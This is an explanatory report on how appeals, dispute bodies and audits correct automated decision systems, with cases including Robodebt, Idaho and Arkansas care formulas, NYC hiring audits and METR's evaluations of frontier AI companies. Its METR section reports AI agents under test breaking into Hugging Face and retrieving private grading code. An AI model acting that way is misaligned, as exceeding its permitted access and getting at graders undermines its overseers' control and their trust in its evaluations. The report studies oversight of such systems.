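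Platforms give various reasons for not sharing content, and sometimes say they can't find it. In October 2025, YouTube argued that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. They later finalised a data-sharing agreement. But over the year to September 2026, YouTube's owner, Google, shared two of the more than 850 pieces of content the Appeals Centre requested.

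Platforms can withhold content from a dispute body with little consequence because its rulings don't bind them. A defendant who ignores a court can lose by default and must then obey the judgment. A platform that ignores a dispute body also loses by default, but it can pay the fee and leave the account suspended. It can even argue, with some justification, that it shouldn't follow a ruling by people who never saw the post.

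Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith, but they interpret this very differently. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. The mix of disputes may explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

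The Appeals Centre has similar trouble. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, mostly for hate speech, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

Making every ruling binding would give private bodies a lot of power over what people can post. A narrower rule could make only default decisions binding and let the platform reopen the case by sending the content, which would give platforms a reason to cooperate. A platform that bans someone for a post should be able to produce the post, even if it objects that it would have to restore a scammer's account whenever it lost a file.

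### AI systems as reviewers

AI could relieve the shortage of time. A current model can read a long file in minutes, at any hour, and apply the same standard to the thousandth appeal as to the first. An agency can also test it on old cases with known answers before using it, which is harder with a new hearing officer. Someone who would otherwise wait six months for a review by a tired person may well be better off with a fast review by a good model.

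But the reviewing system may share the first system's errors. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of a system's mistakes when the two share no flaws. If half of the first system's mistakes come from a shared flaw, and the reviewer misses all of those, it catches only 40%. The two systems will also agree more often, and the deployer may mistake this for evidence that the decisions are right.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found one such shared flaw. Language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across the main models tested. If appeals work the same way, a model reviewing an appeal may favour a refusal letter it wrote, or an appellant who drafted the appeal with the same model.

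Using a model from another developer and hiding the first decision from it should reduce these errors, but different models can still learn the same mistakes from similar data. Galanter's problem also applies to AI reviewers. A deployer can test several of them on a thousand old appeals and choose the one that reverses the fewest decisions, a more precise selection than it could ever make among human arbitrators. Someone other than the deployer should therefore choose the model and write its instructions.

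A sensible arrangement might let an AI reviewer grant appeals on its own but send any appeal it would refuse to a person, who decides before seeing what the original system or the AI reviewer concluded. Deployers would object to mistaken approvals, reasonably so in fraud cases. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act already forbids platforms to decide internal complaints solely by automated means, although a person who accepts the automated decision by default could technically satisfy that rule.

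### What people want from a review

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring processes. They cared most about having a person involved. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which a person made the final decision than one in which AI decided alone. A right to appeal, a way to opt out of AI and a bias audit also made a process more attractive, but their effects were smaller, with the audit's the smallest.

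People didn't value appeals, opt-outs and audits much more when the system made more errors. They seem to want these protections partly for their own sake, so they would still want them if the system were accurate. This weighs against Huq's preference for replacing appeals with audits, even if audits would correct more mistakes.

An employer can exploit the preference for a human reviewer at little expense by having someone approve whatever the software suggests. Applicants can't tell from a job advert whether reviewers do more than that. They could if the employer had to publish how many files each reviewer handles in a day and how often the reviewers disagree with the software.

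## From correcting one case to changing the system

Most reviewing bodies have power only over the case in front of them, so even a good one can leave a faulty system in place. Because few people appeal wrong decisions, an agency can obey every ruling and still keep most of the money its errors save.

The agency has to avoid a ruling that applies to everybody. Like other repeat players, it can settle before the hearing with any appellant who has a good argument against the software itself. If it loses, it may be able to keep the ruling private, or treat it as a decision about one person, and go on sending everyone else the same letters.

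### Robodebt

The Australian government did much of this for years. In 2015 it began using an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The method took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns $13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. If her tax record covers the whole year, averaging makes it look as though she earned $500 in every fortnight she was out of work. Benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so she would appear to owe money. People in this position had to prove they didn't owe the money, and the government often added a 10% fee.

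A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such debts might not comply with the law. In their own analysis that year, officials found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually.

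People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal held first-stage hearings in private, normally without the department, and didn't publish the decisions. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), citing the Royal Commission, reports that 431 first-stage decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepted it.

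The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, found that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. Carney had asked the department for legal arguments and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered and didn't consider whether averaging was lawful.

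The department's lawyers concluded that it had no grounds to appeal. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second stage, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against appealing another ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected it. Its duties in litigation required it to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, but it didn't, so later appellants couldn't rely on a decision they had no way of finding.

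*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had never read the ruling. She explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that her branch of 400 people couldn't read them all. This works out to about 33 decisions per person a year, and only some of them concerned averaging. The branch had also already compiled summaries of the relevant rulings. By 18 May 2017, the department's chief lawyer had received a version that included Carney's, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

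In February 2019, Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, whose ruling the department could not have ignored so easily. Five days later the department recalculated the debt. Deanna Amato sued in June, and the government again took steps to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. By October its lawyers had advised that it had no properly arguable defence to her claim. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

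By the end, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had taken their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts. The government had expected to save A$4.8 billion but lost about A$565 million. The tribunal had helped hundreds of people who appealed, but the Royal Commission concluded that individual appeals could have no noticeable effect on a failure of this size.

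### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish first-stage social security decisions that involve significant legal or policy questions, and that departments tell senior officials about important rulings. Parliament replaced the tribunal with a new one, which opened in October 2024.

The new tribunal must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. A panel of senior members can take cases that raise wider issues, and most other members must consider its rulings in similar cases. The tribunal's president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Parliament also revived an independent council that can investigate and report on such problems. The government had stopped funding the council in its 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt began.

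Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, expected these changes to be enough to prevent another Robodebt. He acknowledged that a department could still avoid a ruling by the senior panel by settling the case on terms that suited the appellant. The president could then refer the issue to ministers and the council, which don't need a live case to look into it. But the council can only report, so the department could still refuse to change.

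Departments can still reject a tribunal's reasoning, as a dispute over a different way of calculating debts soon showed. In August 2024 the old tribunal published a ruling that cast doubt on the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that in October the department announced it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. This time, though, people could read both the ruling and the department's refusal to follow it, which makes the refusal much easier to challenge.

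### Idaho's secret formula

The Idaho dispute over disabled people's care budgets began with a formula that nobody outside the state government could examine. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the people affected, told the US Senate about a client whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the new figure, its lawyers replied that the system was a "trade secret".

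The plaintiffs in the resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, couldn't test the formula, so they relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something away. Someone who doesn't know why her budget fell can't effectively dispute the cut, whether or not the formula was accurate. The court restored the plaintiffs' old budgets, ordered the state to provide the documents behind the calculations, and later extended the protection to everyone in the programme.

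The lawyers could then examine the formula. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state had started with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 to build the formula. One of the discarded records showed a budget of $24 million. A state manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too small.

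The state had also made mistakes harder to correct. Staff used to reconsider some budgets and had raised 62% of those, but the state abolished that step. Participants could still dispute their services before a hearing officer, who could uphold the decision or send it back but had no authority to change a budget.

The judge ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process. The ruling applied to the whole system, and the state agreed to replace the formula, aiming to finish within two years. It missed that goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. One obstacle was that the publisher of the new assessment refused to let participants see its manual. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court's view that using the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles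 of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

The delay wasn't simple obstruction, since the plaintiffs' own lawyers had sat on the group that compared possible assessments, and apparently nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual. But the state had also postponed the launch on its own, without asking the court for more time. In the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the judge held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He refused to impose stronger measures, which he thought would delay the replacement further, and wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". In September 2025 the state was still choosing a new assessment.

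In the meantime, the settlement let participants return to their budget from before the disputed formula if it was higher, so the state bore some of the cost of its own delay.

### Arkansas and the limits of a procedural win

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017), disabled people alleged that the state's algorithm had cut their home-care hours by an average of 43%. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice.

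Officials could fix that fault without changing the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that they proposed an emergency rule allowing the algorithm's use, and that a legislative committee approved the rule the same week. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two. The court ruled that the department had complied with the order by adopting the emergency rule, the newspaper also reported.

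The state couldn't simply go back to its old system, either. In Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal official says Arkansas can't let nurses set the hours at their discretion. The disputes continued after the state abandoned the algorithm. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) describes a settlement over other cuts in the same programme, in which the state also promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

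The Idaho ruling was harder to get around because the judge had found the formula itself unreliable, which the state could not fix by giving public notice. But the plaintiffs in both states had to keep litigating after they won, which is why Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The rules of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, treat individual cases differently from the wider system. If the board decides a post should go back up, Meta must restore it unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies or software. Meta must respond to these recommendations within 60 days but does not have to adopt them. Meta extends a ruling to identical posts in a similar context only if it judges this technically and operationally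 feasible.

One of the board's first cases concerned an Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, which an automated system had removed as nudity. Meta restored the post and argued that the board had nothing left to decide. The board heard the case anyway and recommended that Meta improve its software's ability to recognize text in images. Meta did so, and the board later reported that the improved software had sent thousands of posts to human reviewers in one month instead of removing them automatically. If the board had dismissed the case when Meta restored the post, it couldn't have used the case to recommend this change.

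In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The board keeps this count itself, using what Meta publishes and tells it, and Meta publishes its own progress reports. Both have a reason to favor a high figure, which makes the board look influential and Meta look responsive. Every recommendation also counts equally toward the percentage, whether it involves rewording a help page or rebuilding a detection system.

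### How appeals could trigger a system review

Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets childcare subsidies, and one of its rules treats any regular payment into a parent's bank account as income. In one year, 4,000 families lose their subsidy under this rule. Sixty appeal, and 12 of them win. Only 3 would have won at the 5% success rate for appeals under the city's other rules.

To notice this, the reviewing body should first publish its rulings, without names, and record which rule each one concerned. Someone then has to group the appeals by rule, because a hearing officer who sees one or two of the 12 cases won't spot a pattern. Settlements should count as successful appeals, or the city could keep the total low by paying people before their hearings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that they could do more to learn from tribunal outcomes, particularly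 from cases that settled.

The next step is to set a threshold that automatically starts a review of the rule. If each of the 60 appeals independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of 12 or more wins is

*P*(*X* ≥ 12) = Σ C(60, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(60 − *k*), summed from *k* = 12 to 60, ≈ 0.000036

or about 1 in 28,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the city could have acted on fewer wins. With a threshold of 8, an ordinary rule would set off a review by chance about 1% of the time. A city with 200 such rules would carry out about two needless reviews a year, but it would catch 93% of rules under which the true success rate was 20%. Raising the threshold to 10 would reduce the needless reviews to about one every seven years, but the city would miss about a fifth of the bad rules. A needless review costs some staff time, while a missed fault can leave hundreds of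 families without money, so the lower threshold seems better.

Comparing a rule's appeal results with those of other rules won't reveal a problem if all the rules are bad. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about 80% of the refusals that people appeal, so a rule with 48 successful appeals out of 60 would look normal there. The city should therefore also review any rule under which at least, say, a quarter of appeals succeed.

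Reaching the threshold means that someone independent of the team that runs the software must check whether the rule is faulty. It doesn't prove a fault, since a good legal clinic may have picked the strongest cases. Suppose the reviewer reads the 12 files and finds that in 9 of them the "income" was money that parents had moved between their own accounts. The city should correct the rule, search all 4,000 decisions for similar transfers and decide those cases again. It shouldn't just invite the families to appeal, because most people who get a wrong decision never do. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the remaining decisions, in case the rule has faults that no appeal revealed.

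The review needs a deadline and someone outside the city to enforce it. The tribunal could give the city 90 days to decide the affected cases again, and could extend the deadline if the city asks before it expires. Idaho's experience suggests that an order alone may not be enough, so the law could require the city to restore the affected subsidies if it misses the deadline and keep paying them until it has made new decisions. Some ineligible families would get money, but the city could limit that cost by finishing the new decisions sooner.

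### How much one case can prove

An agency may object that one successful appeal is weak evidence about a system that makes thousands of decisions, and it is often right. People who appeal aren't a random sample, and a parent may win because she brought a document that the city had never seen. If officials rewrote a rule after every sympathetic case, they could easily make it worse for people who never appealed.

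How much a successful appeal shows about other cases depends on why the person won. Carney's reasoning didn't depend on anything unusual about the appellant. If averaged income can't prove one person's debt, it can't prove anyone else's, so another hundred similar cases would add little. Tribunal members disagreed, which was a good reason to get an authoritative ruling, and the department could have sought one by appealing. A sensible rule would make an agency choose, within a fixed time, between appealing a ruling like this and applying it to everyone in the same position.

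When a case depends on facts, the agency can test whether the case is typical, because it has the files for all the others. If a tenth of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong decision. An agency that calls a case exceptional should have to check a random sample and publish the result.

An average isn't a good substitute for checking individual decisions. Idaho defended its formula by showing that the average participant used less than their authorized budget. The judge replied that this could be true while hundreds of people had budgets too small for their needs.

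## Who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

Checking a random sample of decisions is only useful if the checker is competent and willing to report errors. Organizations often hire an auditor to do this. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become what the book's subtitle calls "rituals of verification".

Power was writing about Britain and North America, where audits had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors couldn't watch every operation or lesson, so they examined internal controls, meaning the procedures, records and sign-offs that managers use to check their own work. Such an audit can miss means-ends decoupling, where staff follow a procedure that doesn't achieve its purpose. An AI company could pass by showing a risk register, a named safety officer and the minutes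 of a monthly meeting, even if nobody at the meeting had ever delayed a release.

Checking controls is still useful. If an insurer's staff keep no record of errors in its claims software, they probably don't fix many of them. A missing control is good evidence of a problem, but one that exists on paper is only weak evidence that the system works. Power (2022) later gave a self-critical account of the original argument in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*. That argument describes a broad trend and can't show whether a particular audit is empty, so it helps to look at who controls each part of the audit.

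### Six ways to weaken an audit

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and wants to advertise it as independently audited. It asks three audit firms what they would test and chooses the one that proposes the fewest tests. The company pays the firm, so the firm hopes to be hired again next year. The company limits the audit to sex and race, leaving out age, where its own engineers have noticed a problem. It gives the auditor a summary table but not the applicants' records. The contract lets the company decide what to publish, and it publishes one sentence. If the auditor finds a fault, the company alone decides whether to act on it.

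An honest auditor can't make up for all of this. An auditor who works carefully from a summary table will still miss an error in the records behind it. Fixing one step may also move the problem to another. For instance, a law that makes the company publish the full report gives it more reason to narrow the audit's scope.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with government inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

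The court had thought about conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to recertify every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $500, for an audit. Taking all the readings properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to get the scheme scrapped,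 arguing that the regulator never followed up.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed the rules for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits, called *back-checks*.

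In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were suspiciously close to the limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks.

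Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules. Honest auditors replacing dishonest ones therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants stood to lose the most from an accurate report.

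Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory costs would be tempted to make up the readings.

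A second experiment, at an overlapping set of plants, tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, describes preliminary results. Inspectors visited randomly chosen plants about 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. Those plants received more than twice as many citations, but not significantly more closures, disconnections or other costly penalties, and their pollution didn't fall significantly. The estimated fall was about half of what the better audits had achieved, so there may have been a small real effect. Finding more violations seems to do little to reduce pollution if costly penalties don't follow.

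The audit reforms were cheap. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for the back-checks. But about 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit, and much of this went unpunished. The plant audits had the benefit of an agreed way to measure the pollutants and a legal limit for each one, which AI audits often lack.

### When honesty pays

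A simple inequality describes what the Gujarat reforms changed. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business, *q* the chance that an adverse report loses that business, *c* the chance that someone catches a false clean report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other clients. Reporting the fault costs the auditor *qV* on average, and hiding it costs *cL*. Honesty therefore pays when

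*cL* > *qV*

If a client's business is worth $1 million to an auditor and an adverse report has a 40% chance of losing it, issuing that report costs the auditor $400,000 on average. If only 5% of false reports come to light, the auditor's loss from being caught, *L*, must exceed $400,000 ÷ 0.05, or $8 million, to outweigh that cost.

An audit firm worth $3 million can't lose $8 million, so raising the fine further would have no effect on it. Honesty would be more profitable than dishonesty only if the chance of getting caught rose above about 13%. This is a serious limitation for AI auditing, where many specialist firms are small.

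Assigning auditors changes the other side of the inequality. If a regulator chooses the auditor, an adverse report might have only a 5% chance of losing the auditor future work, and *L* need only exceed $1 million. If back-checks also catch one in five false reports, *L* need only exceed $250,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a regulator may gain more by changing who picks the auditor than by threatening larger penalties.

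The inequality treats dishonesty as a deliberate choice. Many auditors would report the fault even at a loss, and others may talk themselves into a lenient reading without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, although the Gujarat auditors readily changed their reports when their incentives changed. Some clients want a strict auditor because they have a good product and need to convince a sceptical customer. For them, an adverse report may be the service they are paying for, and *q* could be close to zero.

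### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has one of the first laws requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the agency that enforces it, told the city council that employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) and the city's rule for applying it require an independent auditor, who cannot have helped to develop or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement close to Gujarat's old system.

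| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The employer or vendor |
| Pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The employer or vendor |
| Sets the scope | The state | The state | The city |
| Controls access | The plant, on scheduled visits | The plant, except for unannounced back-checks | The employer or vendor, which holds the data |
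| Sees the result | The regulator and the plant | The regulator and the plant | The public, in a summary the employer posts |
| Acts on the result | The regulator, which barely read the reports | The regulator | Nobody has to |

The audit compares how often the tool selects or gives high scores to applicants of different sexes and races. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an audit showing that its tool selects black applicants half as often as white ones, and the law would let it keep using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination, but a rejected applicant would have to sue under them.

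Most employers seem to publish neither audits nor notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace an employer's discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has decided that its tool isn't covered because a recruiter's judgement counts for more than the software's score.

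An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to keep it quiet, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use without an audit could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. These fines would matter to employers only if they expected somebody to check.

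By 2025, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues had gathered 116 audits for their paper *Auditing the Audits*. A published audit may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because the city's rule sometimes lets the auditor use data pooled from several employers with the same tool. The selection rates also leave out people whose race or sex was not recorded, although the auditor has to report how many there are. If most applicants skip those questions, the published comparison covers only a minority of them, who may not be typical.

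In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The city mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached the agency responsible.

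The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the city's own work. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems at the same companies. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. The repeated review was in effect a back-check by an office that the city agency hadn't chosen and didn't pay. Without it, the city's low counts would have looked like signs of good compliance and satisfied applicants.

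DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but neither step changes who chooses or pays the auditor. The city could copy Gujarat by charging employers a standard fee, assigning auditors from a list and having another firm recalculate a fifth of the results from the original records.

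Illinois instead prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires notice, under amendments to its human rights law in force since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Producing a document is a harder way to comply with a ban on discrimination, but applicants still need evidence to enforce the ban, and a good audit would be one source.

### A proposal for frontier AI

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable AI systems, are harder to audit. An auditor of a hiring system can at least count who gets an interview, but an auditor of a frontier developer may have to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, whether thieves could steal it, or whether managers listened to the staff who tested it.

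*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses unreleased models, because a model can cause harm before release.

Their independence rules deal with most of the weaknesses in Gujarat's old system. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, as the US accounting oversight board can with financial auditors. They are less definite about payment and ask only that others urgently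 explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to state which of four levels of assurance it provides. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the top two aren't yet feasible. Labels like these would stop a company from presenting a few days of testing as a full audit. The labels would also have an expiry condition, since a conclusion about a model can become misleading within weeks if the company changes the model.

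Several of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that assess AI models and would probably carry out such audits. They have relevant experience but also an interest in more audits, so it's to their credit that they want auditors to be audited too.

### A pledge and a law

Governments have started to ask for outside evaluation. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic did in September 2026, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If a company chooses its own partner, it can replace that partner after a critical report.

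Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The annual requirement prevents a company from going without an auditor after a bad report, but the company can still replace the auditor unless another rule prevents it, such as a fixed term of several years or appointment by the state. With a fixed term, *q* is close to zero until the contract comes up for renewal.

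Random assignment would be difficult at first. Gujarat had dozens of qualified audit firms, but very few organizations can currently evaluate a frontier model, and some of them may have worked for every major developer. A regulator could still choose among those few and collect the fees itself.

### METR at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out two investigations inside AI companies in 2026. The first followed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organization, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI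 didn't pay them.

OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, except where marked, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The limits on scope may have mattered more. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI set the investigation period as 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its dates, but an investigator who set the period independently could have followed the agents for another week.

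The Decoder reports that METR afterwards called for much deeper investigations, deep enough to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The US agency that investigates air crashes can take that long, and it doesn't need an airline's permission to start. An AI company that invites investigators in can end the visit when it likes and still get credit for an independent investigation.

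### METR at Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic and a longer relationship with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of AI speeding up its own research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey that Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

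METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

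Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In exchange, METR could disclose that it had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

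METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The review may have contributed to that statement, but a company preparing to sell shares must also by law tell investors about important developments, so Anthropic might have said the same without it.

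An unpaid evaluator still has part of the auditor's incentive problem. METR can't do this work if companies stop giving it access. In this case *q* seems to have been low. Anthropic gave METR more access after its critical review in May, and announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. One company's behaviour over a few months can't show what would happen if an evaluator recommended stopping a profitable release.

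Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with Accenture, a large consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI. The disclosure rule that Brundage and colleagues propose would let outsiders see how much other business an evaluator does with the company.

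### Security and secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details about computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It redacted METR's report to avoid speeding up other AI developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if faster development is dangerous. Every auditor with access also gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but described both incidents as near-misses.

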